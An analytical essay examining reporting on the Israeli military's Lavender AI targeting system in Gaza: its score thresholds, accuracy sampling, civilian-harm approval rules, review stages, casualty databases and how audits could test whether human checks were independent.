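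It was also unclear who counted as a member of Hamas. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, and whether someone who has left the organization still is. A. said the limit of 20 civilian deaths applied to "every person who wore a Hamas uniform in the past year or two". Taken literally, this would include men who had left before the war, although A. may have been describing current members loosely.

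Kingsley (2024) describes an even wider category in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation published on December 26, 2024. The investigation reports that military targets included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and that one intelligence unit looked specifically for civilians who provided financial services to militant groups. A lookout who warns fighters of approaching troops may well be taking a direct part in hostilities. A money changer is harder to fit into the IDF's definition unless he also belongs to the armed group. The IDF says its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. If so, either the army already counted money changers before October 7, or officers began to apply the same definition more loosely.

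### The score threshold and the figure of 37,000

The people who trained Lavender also had to decide who was an operative. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source does not consider militants. Some of them may also have served in the military wing, so some of these labels may have been correct. The source objected that the software would learn from how these employees communicated. It could then give high scores to other people with ordinary civilian contacts, even if they had no friends or relatives at the ministry.

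Staff could also change the threshold, the score above which Lavender treated a person as a suspected militant. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The invented figures below show how changing the threshold can affect a list of suspected militants. Precision is the share of people on the list who are actually militants.

| Score threshold | People listed | In the military wing | Police and civil defence | Others | Precision, military wing only | Precision if police and civil defence count |
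|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 300 | 200 | 95% | 98% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 70 | 35,000 | 25,000 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 71.4% | 90% |
| 60 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 15,000 people, of whom only 7,500 are in the military wing. If officers have already attacked everyone above 80, half of their new targets will be the wrong people, even though 71.4 percent of the full list is correct. Lowering the threshold again, to 60, adds 25,000 people, of whom only a fifth are in the military wing.

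The last two columns describe the same people. With a threshold of 70, an honest reviewer who counted police and civil defence workers as operatives would report that the list was 90 percent correct, while one who counted only the military wing would report 71.4 percent.

Lowering the threshold identifies more militants, so it can be sensible if analysts then investigate each person. It is dangerous when the score largely determines who is targeted, as Abraham's sources say it did.

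B. said the figure of 37,000 depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, he said, the software flagged police officers and civil defence personnel, on whom it would be "a shame to waste bombs". He seems to treat a lower threshold and a broader definition as the same thing. They had much the same effect for the officer receiving the names, but staff could have lowered a threshold in moments, while broadening the definition through new training labels would have had no effect until someone retrained the software.

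Lavender listed this many people only at its peak, which The Guardian places "at one stage early in the war". The figure is therefore the size of the longest list the sources knew of, not an estimate of how many fighters Hamas had. Some officers may have treated the list as a queue. C. told Abraham that if somebody averted an attack, officers moved on to the next target because there were "another 36,000 waiting". The IDF denied to +972 Magazine that such a kill list existed.

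The New York Times describes Lavender in terms closer to the IDF's. Based on accounts from 16 soldiers and officials, Kingsley writes that Israel had long maintained databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, one of which was code-named Lavender. The article does not mention scores. Abraham's sources, by contrast, say the army developed Lavender for this war. If Lavender was mainly an older database of suspects, analysts could have entered many of the 37,000 over the years. That would not explain why the number rose and fell with a threshold, unless a separate program ranked the entries.

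The newspaper also found that units used different criteria. Some officers said they confirmed someone as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his own role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. A policeman with no role in the fighting would probably have been confirmed only in the units that relied on Lavender's list. Some of the three officers may also have spoken to Abraham, but the evidence of stricter units is new and counts in the IDF's favour. It also shows that some analysts found time for a better test during the same war.

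### The order of October 7

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, Israel's military leadership ordered a major change in who could approve a strike. According to Kingsley, mid-ranking officers could now attack thousands of militants and sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, including the lowest-ranking fighters. They could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. They needed senior commanders' approval only for targets too close to a sensitive site, such as a school or health facility, and the commanders regularly gave it.

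The order therefore added targets and removed a layer of review from many of them. A mid-ranking officer could now approve a strike that might once have gone to a senior commander because of the expected harm.

The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence for how officers used Lavender. The New York Times drew on dozens of military records and on interviews with over 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had taken part in vetting targets, approving strikes or carrying them out. The newspaper says it verified the orders with officers who knew what was in them. A senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The IDF, which admits that some of its rules changed, replied that its forces had consistently followed the law.

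The leadership changed the limits several more times, as the newspaper's account shows:

| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Officers approved many strikes only if they expected no harm to civilians; they could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more |
| October 7, 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike |
| October 8 | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
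| October 10 | The leadership removed the daily limit |
| November 5 | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

These dates fit A.'s recollection that the limit was 20 for most of his service and that the army lowered it only later. They fit B.'s account less well. He told Abraham that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made it hard to attack anyone whose family was home, and later rose again. His unit may have had its own stricter limit for a time, or he may have misremembered the numbers.

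Military officials told the New York Times that the daily limit of 500 was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might have understood it as a quota they had to reach. The limit of 20 raises the same problem, since people following an order can come to treat its maximum as normal.

### What the number allowed an officer to do

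Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF denies ever giving "automatic authorization" for a fixed number of civilian deaths, including the figures from *NAZA* of 20 deaths for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The IDF says such numbers only determine how senior the approving commander must be and, according to JTA, adds that this commander can still refuse.

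A company's spending limits work similarly. A manager who can spend up to $20,000 without asking her boss still has to decide whether each purchase is worth the money. But if nobody ever asks her to justify her purchases, she may start to treat anything under $20,000 as already approved.

American practice shows that the IDF's explanation is plausible. In an interview quoted by Abraham, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command to carry one out. The expected number of civilian deaths determined who had to approve a strike, as the IDF says its own numbers did. But the American limit was much lower, typically zero for a low-level commander, according to Gersten.

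The October 7 order also partly fits the IDF's explanation. It gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes endangering up to a certain number of civilians, and Kingsley reports that strikes endangering more than 100 needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders. But he also describes four risk levels in Israeli protocols, which allow no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. The highest became the standard on October 7. A protocol that "allows" up to 20 deaths sounds more like a permission than a rule about who must decide, although the newspaper may have simplified the wording.

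The disagreement is therefore about strikes below the threshold. The IDF says an officer still had to weigh each one separately. Abraham's sources say officers applied the number to all suspected junior militants without weighing each strike. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* quotes a witness in *NAZA* who said that 20 "became the benchmark" and that "they were official orders". The order the New York Times describes would fit either practice. If officers had often rejected strikes on junior militants at, say, 12 expected deaths because the man was not important enough, that would support the IDF, but the IDF has not published any such decisions.

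Some of the official denials are narrower than they first appear. JTA reports that the IDF denied ever having a threshold of 200 and said the real thresholds were "much lower", without giving them. That description would fit a threshold of 20. Similarly, the denial of "automatic" authorization leaves open whether a mid-ranking officer could approve 20 expected deaths after weighing them.

An earlier denial is harder to reconcile with the reporting. In April 2024, an IDF spokesman wrote on X that the military had targeted no Hamas member in a strike expected to cause 100 civilian casualties, according to The Washington Times. Four officers involved in target selection told the New York Times that senior leaders had occasionally permitted strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them cited the late October 2023 strike on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The monitoring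 group Airwars estimates that the strike killed at least 125 other people. That toll does not prove what officers expected beforehand, but the four officers were describing what senior leaders had approved. One of Abraham's sources gave a higher figure, saying that the army authorized about 300 civilian deaths to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal. The seven points that Ben Kimon quotes from the IDF's October 2026 reply do not repeat the April 2024 denial.

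The evidence that the IDF approved a strike expected to kill 500 people is much weaker. It comes from one witness's hesitant remark in *NAZA*. The IDF says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll close to that. It adds that nobody has seriously alleged such a death toll, but this doesn't address the witness's claim, which was about an approval. The film does not establish that 500 people died. The New York Times investigation gives 500 as the daily limit for all strikes together. The witness could have confused the two, although there is no evidence that he did.

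Whichever side is right about the rule, the limit covers only the people around the target, who is presumed to be a militant. Suppose officers attack 100 people from the invented list with a threshold of 70, and each strike kills five bystanders. The files would record 500 civilian deaths and 100 dead militants. But about 29 of the 100 would not belong to the military wing. If all 29 were civilians, the strikes would have killed about 529 civilians and 71 militants. The officers could have stayed well within a limit of 20 and weighed every strike carefully, but in those 29 cases they would have weighed civilian deaths against a military advantage that did not exist.

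### The stages after the analyst

The IDF's main answer to such concerns is that an analyst's conclusion only starts the process. In a September 2026 briefing, an unnamed military official described the stages that follow. JNS listed five stages in all. *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, an i24NEWS article (Oseran, 2026), lists seven because it divides the intelligence work into two stages and adds a review after the strike.

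| Stage | i24NEWS | JNS | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | 1 | 1 | What the sources together show |
| Verification by another intelligence officer | 2 | 1 | Whether to put the target forward |
| Operational planning | 3 | 2 | Weapon, timing and desired effect |
| Legal review | 4 | 3 | Whether the strike is lawful, and on what conditions |
| Commander's decision | 5 | 4 | Whether to approve, change or reject the strike |
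| Real-time assessment | 6 | 5 | Whether new information should change or stop the strike |
| Review after the strike | 7 | Not counted | What the outcome was |

The planners are not intelligence staff, and neither account describes them as responsible for establishing who the target is. According to the IDF's written reply, "only" authorized intelligence officers identify targets, while other professionals plan the strikes. Planners could still notice something odd, such as an address that turns out to be a clinic.

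The two accounts differ more seriously on what the lawyers review. JNS reports that legal advisers examine both the intelligence and the operational plan, whereas i24NEWS mentions only the plan. If the lawyers do read the intelligence, they can see whether it shows that someone belongs to the military wing or just has a government job. This would be a useful check on a broad criterion, because lawyers are well placed to notice when evidence does not meet the legal definition. It would be less useful against a mistaken phone number, unless they could consult the original records and not just the summary.

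It is also unclear whether a lawyer reviewed every strike. Kingsley writes that a group of officers is "usually" meant to analyse each attack plan and that it "often" includes a military lawyer. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about military protocol after October 7, while some commanders tried hard to maintain standards.

When the commander makes his decision, "analysts don't sit at his table", the official told i24NEWS. This limits what analysts can say about the final decision, and it also means the analyst is not there to tell the commander how certain the man's identification is. The commander has to rely on the file or on another intelligence officer who knows the case.

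JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike* describes such meetings. Its author served in COGAT, the military body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, during the Gaza operations of 2008 to 2014, and joined dozens of discussions about targets. The professionals examined what made a target a military objective, but most of the questions the author lists concern nearby homes and schools, the choice of munition, the direction of the attack and the time of day. In some discussions nobody disputed that the target was legitimate. The account is first-hand evidence that commanders and their advisers took civilian harm seriously, but it comes from wars in which the army attacked far fewer people at home and had more time to investigate each one.

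Abraham's source C. describes a much narrower discussion in autumn 2023. For junior targets, C. said, "the only question" was whether the building could be attacked given the expected collateral damage. C. worked with the automated programs and may not have seen everything a commander considered. In both this account and the official one, the later stages dealt largely with civilian harm.

The official's examples are also about harm to civilians. He told i24NEWS that later steps could reduce an analyst's high casualty estimate by narrowing the target, changing the weapon or the timing, or using updated evacuation data. JNS quotes him as saying that the military cancelled or did not approve "numerous" strikes because of the risk to civilians. Neither article mentions a planner, lawyer or commander who stopped a strike because the man targeted was not a militant. The official may have left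 out such cases, since he was answering a film about civilian deaths and had reason to choose examples on that subject.

The IDF told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender. This is the one IDF claim that would require someone above the analyst to examine the evidence of membership, because superiors had to know where the analyst's conclusion came from. They could have seen the problem in a file that named Lavender as its only source, but not in one that just called the man a confirmed Hamas operative. The IDF did not say how often superiors overruled an analyst for this reason. If the three officers who spoke to the newspaper are right, superiors in some units accepted relying on Lavender alone.

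Requiring a more senior commander's approval does not solve this problem either. *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the IDF began requiring approval from the highest echelon for every targeted killing in Gaza. This may well lead to fewer strikes and more careful decisions, but a general who receives the same summary as a mid-ranking officer is no better able to notice that it describes the wrong man.

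The real-time assessment is the later stage most likely to expose a mistaken identity, because it can bring in new information. The official said that people at the beginning of the chain never see this information. If the file describes a fighter of 25 and a drone crew sees that the man who comes home every evening is 70, the crew has evidence that doesn't depend on his phone records. But the crew can hardly see whether he belongs to Hamas, and a civil defence worker whom Lavender had wrongly marked would look exactly like the man in his file.

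Officers did not always check this late. Eight of them told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

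Even a check made minutes before a strike can fail if it relies on the target's phone. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* retells the account of a soldier in *NAZA*, who remembered a father who had gone out before the military bombed his apartment. The father had left his phone behind, and his two young daughters were at home. The soldier did not say how officers had concluded that the man was there, and nobody has publicly confirmed the case. If they were tracking the phone, it would still have shown him at home, while a camera pointed at the door could have shown him leaving.

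## What the reported accuracy check and the strike records show

To learn how often it marks the wrong people, an army has to investigate a sample of its targets or establish afterwards whom its strikes killed. Checks before a strike can stop individual mistakes, but they do not measure the error rate. Abraham's sources say the IDF tested a sample of Lavender's results early in the war but stopped following up strikes on junior militants.

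### The sample of several hundred

Abraham reports that intelligence staff "manually" checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged the system 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, he reports, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists. Abraham does not give the exact sample size, the date of the check or the reviewers' instructions, and he relies on his sources' word for the result. The IDF says in its public explanation that it verifies Lavender's data, but gives no accuracy figure.

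If the sources are right, the army sensibly had people check a random sample of those Lavender had marked before relying on it. The resulting estimate of precision is that about nine in ten people on the list at that time belonged there. The estimate doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed, because the reviewers looked only at people it had marked. It also applies only to the score threshold then in use, which officers later lowered.

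It is unclear what the reviewers counted as correct. Abraham describes the result as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere takes it to mean that 10 percent of the targets were not in the military wing. If the reviewers counted policemen as affiliated with Hamas, the share of targets outside the military wing was higher than 10 percent.

The reported accuracy figure may not include the mistake that B. called the most common. If a fighter has given his phone to his brother, a reviewer deciding whether the fighter belongs to Hamas will correctly answer yes. That answer counts as a success in the review, even if the army later tracks the phone and bombs the brother.

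The same is true when a target moves, since Lavender could have identified him correctly even if he was not home when the building was bombed. One of Abraham's sources recalled a case in which intelligence staff had determined that a man was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., and the staff then found out that he had taken his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the target was not there.

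Reviewers may also miss the software's mistakes, because the same misleading record can persuade both. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that reviewers never reject a real militant. In every row, they examine 300 people and reject 30, so they report 90 percent accuracy. The rows differ in what share of the wrong names the reviewers recognize.

| Wrong names the reviewers recognize | Wrong names actually in the sample | True precision |
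|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 90% |
| Three in four | 40 | 86.7% |
| Half | 60 | 80% |
| One in four | 120 | 60% |

Reviewers may also have rejected some real militants because they found too little evidence about them, since Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If 15 of the 30 rejected people were in fact militants, and the reviewers made no other mistakes, Lavender's true precision was 95 percent. Nobody outside the army can say which error was larger without knowing what evidence the reviewers had.

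### From the sample to 37,000 names

Even if the reviewers judged every case correctly, a sample gives only an approximate figure for the whole list. Suppose they examined 300 people and found 270 correct. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Wilson's formula for it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

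Here p is the share the reviewers found correct (0.9), n is the size of the sample (300) and z is 1.96, the standard value for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from 86.1 to 92.9 percent, so between 7.1 and 13.9 percent of the names would be wrong. In a list of 37,000, that is roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people, with 3,700 as the central estimate.

"Several hundred" could mean a smaller or larger sample, but this changes the answer only modestly:

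| Assumed sample | Found correct | 95% interval for precision | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 2,400 to 5,500 |
| 300 | 270 | 86.1% to 92.9% | 2,600 to 5,100 |
| 500 | 450 | 87.1% to 92.3% | 2,800 to 4,800 |

These ranges account only for chance in drawing the sample. They rest on the assumptions that the sample was random, that the reviewers were right about everyone in it, and that the 37,000 names came from the same threshold and the same definition of an operative as the sample. The last assumption is the weakest, because 37,000 was the peak of a list that grew whenever staff relaxed its criteria.

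As an invented example, suppose the list had 20,000 names at the time of the check and 90 percent of them were right, leaving 2,000 wrong. If the army then relaxed the criteria and added 17,000 names, of which only 60 percent were right, it would add 6,800 wrong names. The full list would then have 8,800 wrong names, far above the top of the range in the table, even though the original check was accurate.

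Abraham describes only one sample, but the army could have repeated the check whenever it lowered the threshold. At half an hour per person, a sample of 300 would take 150 hours, which 13 analysts could finish in one 12-hour shift.

The range also measures errors in the list of names rather than wrongful deaths. It is not known whether the people the army attacked were more or less likely to be militants than the others on the list. If officers began with the people who had the highest scores, they would have made fewer mistakes at first.

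Human analysts make mistakes too, but even a more accurate method can produce thousands of them when an army applies it to tens of thousands of people. The pre-war procedure covered only a few dozen. Neither Abraham's sources nor the IDF gives an error rate for that procedure, but if it had been wrong 20 percent of the time, twice Lavender's reported rate, a list of 50 would have contained ten wrong names.

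### Following up a strike

An army can also check whether its targets were militants by examining what happens after a strike. According to Abraham, Israeli intelligence used to carry out a bomb damage assessment (BDA) after every assassination strike, to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. Staff listened to phone calls between bereaved relatives. These calls could be a strong check on the original identification because the relatives don't know what is in the target's file. For example, if they mention his job as a mathematics teacher, staff may begin to doubt that he was a full-time fighter.

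Abraham's sources say that the army dropped this procedure for junior militants marked using AI, to save time. One source had told Local Call in an earlier investigation that, for most targets, staff received only an air force report on whether the building had been destroyed. If so, the army could not use its strike results to check whether the 90 percent figure still held.

Some information did come back, because sources described strikes on homes when the target was not there. They probably learned of his absence by chance or because he turned up elsewhere. A dead target who had never been a militant would not turn up later, so the sources were least likely to learn of this kind of mistake.

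### The database of named militants

The best public evidence of which militants Israel believed it had killed comes from a classified database of the Military Intelligence Directorate. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained its figures for a joint investigation in August 2025, which +972 published as *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. The IDF confirmed that the database exists.

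It holds the names of 47,653 people whom the directorate considers active in a military wing, 34,973 of them in Hamas and 12,702 in Palestinian Islamic Jihad (a few belong to both). The investigation's sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the army had acquired. The outlets could not verify this. In May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. One source said that each death recorded as certain is linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The journalists obtained only the totals, not the names or the intelligence.

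The vast majority of the 8,900 were junior, so the army did at some point establish what had happened to thousands of junior operatives. This counts against the idea that nobody cared whether they had died. But the army may have learned of the deaths months later, from captured documents or bodies on the battlefield, and the totals do not show how many of these operatives died in strikes that began with Lavender.

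Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The outlets subtracted the named militants and concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians, or 86 percent if they subtracted only the militants whose deaths were certain.

The IDF gave two different replies. At the end of July, it told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting dead militants was complex and involved cross-referencing many sources, and it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect. It said its assessments relied on BDA and cross-checks against sources including the groups' own documents. It did not give a corrected number or explain why its answer had changed.

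Critics mainly object to counting everyone outside the 8,900 as a civilian. All Israel News argues that the figure includes only militants whom the IDF could name, and that thousands of unnamed fighters also died. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, calls the 83 percent claim "highly questionable". The intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the true number of dead militants was probably higher, since the database leaves out unidentified members and people who fought without belonging to either group. All Israel News complains that the Guardian left this passage out of its version.

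This objection is correct, so "at least" in the headline is too strong. But Israeli officials have generally claimed one or two dead civilians for every militant, and those ratios would hold only if the database omitted many dead fighters. At two to one, 17,667 of the 53,000 dead would be militants, so the database would have to omit about 8,800, nearly as many as it contains. At one to one, it would have to omit 17,600. An omission of 8,800 is possible, because American intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war, and the captured documents may not name them.

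The other main objection is that the death toll comes from Hamas. It is the first of five objections by Salo Aizenberg, of the media-monitoring group HonestReporting, cited in Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025). The economist Michael Spagat, whose team surveyed deaths in Gaza independently, told the German broadcaster DW that Gaza's health ministry was not exaggerating. In his study, women, children and the elderly made up well over half of the violent deaths. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) notes that recent work by public health experts suggests the ministry may have missed a significant number of violent deaths. A higher total would raise the civilian share unless many of the uncounted dead were fighters.

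The table shows how the result depends on the two numbers. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, gave the figure of 20,000 militants in January 2025. The 20,000 uncounted deaths added in the last row are only an illustration.

| Militants killed | Total deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (named, certain) | 53,000 | 86.2% |
| 8,900 (named, certain or probable) | 53,000 | 83.2% |
| 20,000 (Halevi's figure) | 53,000 | 62.3% |
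| 8,900 (named, certain or probable) | 73,000 | 87.8% |

Halevi's figure has weaker support than the database. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that some of the high official counts probably came from an older database of the army's Southern Command, which had estimated 17,000 dead militants without a list of names. An official security source confirmed that the early counts relied largely on commanders' reports. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", but an officer in the battalion said all but two had been unarmed.

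The same habit could make a check of Lavender's accuracy unreliable. If staff count everyone killed in an approved strike as a militant because their file listed them as one, the records will show that the strikes hit militants no matter how many files were wrong.

### Why the civilian share does not measure misidentification

The civilian share of deaths depends on how often the target is a civilian and how many other civilians die with him. Most civilians killed in a strike on a home are there with the target, so a civilian share of 83 percent does not by itself show that Lavender usually marked the wrong people.

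Let e be the share of targets who are civilians and b the average number of civilian bystanders killed in each strike. If every strike kills its target and no other militants, then:

civilian share = (e + b) ÷ (1 + b)

Very different combinations give the same answer. Each row of this invented table describes 100 strikes:

| Targets who were civilians | Bystanders killed per strike | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
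|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 90 | 450 | 83.3% |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 250 | 83.3% |

The civilian share of deaths alone cannot distinguish the army in the first row from the one in the last. The first never marks the wrong man but accepts many civilian deaths around each target. Half of the targets marked by the last army are wrong, but it kills fewer bystanders.

The real total is even harder to interpret, because it includes people killed by ground troops and in strikes on tunnels, high-rises and rocket launchers, many of which had nothing to do with Lavender. The civilian share of deaths also stayed high after Abraham reported that the disputed practice had stopped. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from the conflict monitor Acled to put the share at nearly 94 percent in the offensive that began in March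 2025, almost a year after his report. At least part of that share must have had other causes.

The database does not count misidentified targets either. If its list came from the groups' own documents, a schoolteacher whom Lavender had wrongly marked should not be on it. His death would be included in the 53,000 but not the 8,900, just as a neighbour's would. If some names came from Lavender, he might be listed as a dead militant.

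The size of the list gives a rough idea of how many militants Lavender missed. If 90 percent of the 37,000 were real militants, it had found 33,300. Even if all of them were among the 47,653 people in the later database, about 14,000 others were not on Lavender's longest list. Some may have joined during the war, and the army may have left out others it already knew, so this is only an indication. It suggests that Lavender could have missed many militants even if the 90 percent precision figure is correct.

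Records of individual strikes are more informative than totals. Airwars' *Israel has published hundreds of airstrike videos*, a joint investigation with Sky News, matched clips released by the Israeli military with verified cases of civilian harm. This can connect a particular strike with the people who died in it. But to recognize a misidentified target, researchers would also have to know whom the IDF meant to hit. The IDF also chose which videos to release, so they are not a random sample of its strikes.

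### The IDF's reviews of incidents

The IDF rejects the suggestion in *NAZA* that it ignored the effects of its strikes. In the October 2026 response quoted by Ben Kimon, it says it works to assess the aftermath, including unintended civilian harm, and that these assessments "have prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents". According to JTA, the IDF adds that several units tracked the outcomes of strikes and reports of civilian casualties, and that the film's interviewees do not appear to have served in those units.

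This could reconcile the two accounts, because an intelligence officer who sent a name forward and never heard about it again might conclude that nobody followed up, even while a separate unit was examining the damage. But Abraham's sources say that the assessment intelligence staff used to do was cancelled for junior targets. Other units' work would not replace it unless somebody told the analysts, or the people who maintained Lavender, what those units had found.

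The IDF (2025) had already told the New York Times in January 2025 that it was examining "many hundreds of incidents and allegations" and that the war had involved tens of thousands of targeting missions. If those numbers were, for example, 900 and 30,000, the cases under examination would be equal to 3 percent of the missions. The share of air strikes under examination would be lower, since some of the incidents involved ground troops.

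How the IDF chose the incidents matters more than their number. Reviews usually begin when something looks wrong, such as a death toll far above the estimate or a complaint from an aid organization. A strike that kills a wrongly marked man and the four relatives officers expected to die with him looks successful in the records. The reviews cannot give an error rate unless the IDF also examined strikes that had raised no suspicion.

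The January statement gives no results and refers readers to another IDF publication that describes the investigative mechanisms. According to JTA's summary, the October 2026 response gives one outcome, which is that the IDF changed its instructions for areas near aid distribution sites after several incidents in which civilians died there. Progressive Hub, an American left-wing website, reports that the IDF dismissed two officers after the strike that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. These cases show that reviews could have consequences, but the reports do not connect either case with Gospel or Lavender.

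In its reply to the New York Times, the IDF also objects to judging strikes by their results. It says that what matters, militarily and legally, is the harm officers estimated beforehand. This is a good defence for a commander who made a reasonable decision on the information he had. It does not apply to a test of the information itself, which requires comparing that information with what happened.

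The IDF also responded to the three officers who had said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to approve someone as a target. It said it was "currently unaware" of any such case and could not assess the claim because the officers were anonymous. But it did not need their names to search its own target files for people whom analysts had approved based on Lavender alone.

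## What evidence could show whether the checks were independent

The target files would show only what officers wrote in them. The computer systems may also have recorded details such as who opened a file, when, and which recordings they played. The IDF has not said what its systems logged in October 2023 or whether it still has the logs. Any surviving logs would be better evidence than either side has offered so far, because nobody wrote them to support a later argument.

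### Records that would separate the accounts

Abraham's sources say officers got permission to adopt Lavender's lists around October 21, 2023, so the weeks after that date matter most. The table shows what the records on suspected junior militants should contain if analysts followed the rules the IDF describes, and what they should contain if officers instead worked as Abraham's sources say.

| Record | If analysts followed the IDF's stated rules | If officers worked as Abraham's sources say | Would it separate the accounts? |
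|---|---|---|---|
| Approving officer's name | On every target | On every target | No |
| Time spent on each file | Varies, and longer when the evidence conflicts | Often under a minute | Partly |
| Original recordings and documents opened | Usually, before approval | Rarely, apart from a few seconds of a call | Yes |
| Share of suggestions rejected | Depends on how many were wrong | About the share of phones that women were using | Not without the reasons |
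| Reasons for rejection | Include wrong phone owners and civilian jobs | Almost always that the target was a woman | Yes |
| Sources added after the suggestion | Common | Rare | Yes, if they have a separate origin |
| Names entered in tracking software | Each has an earlier examination on record | Large batches have none | Yes |
| Dated versions of the SOP and related orders | Require an examination throughout | Include a waiver from about October 21 | Yes, for the rule but not for the practice |
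| Score threshold settings | None exist, or each drop brings more rejections | Drop on days short of targets, with no rise in rejections | Yes, together with the rejection records |

A signature on every target would fit both the military's account and the investigative reporting, so records of what a second officer examined would be more useful evidence. If another officer verifies the analyst's data, as the military source told JNS, the logs should show that both of them opened the evidence and that the officer opened more than the analyst's summary.

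The length of time a file was open is fairly weak evidence. An officer may leave a file on the screen while doing something else, and short times would support Abraham's sources only where nobody had examined the man's file before. An average for the whole army could also mislead, since officers told the New York Times that some units demanded much better evidence than others. The IDF would have to break the figures down by unit and by week.

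Lawyers' logs raise a similar problem. In Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott calculates from IDF announcements that the air force hit about 36 targets an hour in the first hundred hours of its campaign. He guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they reviewed everything, each had about 17 minutes per target. In a comment on the article, a former American military lawyer named Cox, who had taken part in thousands of such reviews, objected that not every file needs one. He said that having a lawyer review every file is good practice only where staffing allows. Files without a lawyer's signature would therefore not show that the army broke the law, but they would contradict the military source in JNS, who said every strike must pass legal review.

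Rejection rates reveal little about whether the checks were independent unless the reasons are also known. Suppose that of 1,000 people whom Lavender marked, 100 were the wrong people, and 30 of those were women using a militant's old phone. An officer who checked only the target's sex would reject 30 names. A careful analyst would also reject 30 names from a list that contained only 30 mistakes. Recorded reasons such as "the number changed hands in August" or "he works for the civil defence" would show that someone had looked at the evidence.

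According to Opinio Juris, Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, says lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed and sent them back. The recorded reasons would show whether any were rejected because the evidence of membership in the military wing was weak.

A log of threshold settings would show whether Lavender scored people, and it might also explain why the reported error figures differ. According to The Times of Israel, a witness in *NAZA* says Lavender had a 15 percent margin of error and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The figures from 2024 were 10 percent and 37,000 people. Both sets could be right if they come from different dates, or if many of the people had two phones.

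Even complete logs would not be enough to show whether the checks were independent, because an analyst can open five recordings that all come from the same reassigned phone. Four tests could help. An audit team with security clearance and access to the IDF's data would have to run them.

### Tracing sources to their origin

The team would draw a random sample of people whom officers approved as targets between October 21 and the end of November 2023, including people the army never attacked. It would list the evidence in each file at the moment of approval, trace each item to the original recording, image, document or human report, and note who connected the item to the person and why. Items that depend on the same connection, such as the link between a phone number and the person's name, would count as one origin. Last, the team would check which origins the software used for its suggestion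 and which the analyst opened.

The test is how often analysts, before approving a person as a target, had opened at least one source of information that the software had not used. If they had done so for 80 percent of the people approved, that would strongly support the IDF's account. A figure of 5 percent would mean that analysts had mostly rechecked the material the software had already used, as the reporting suggests.

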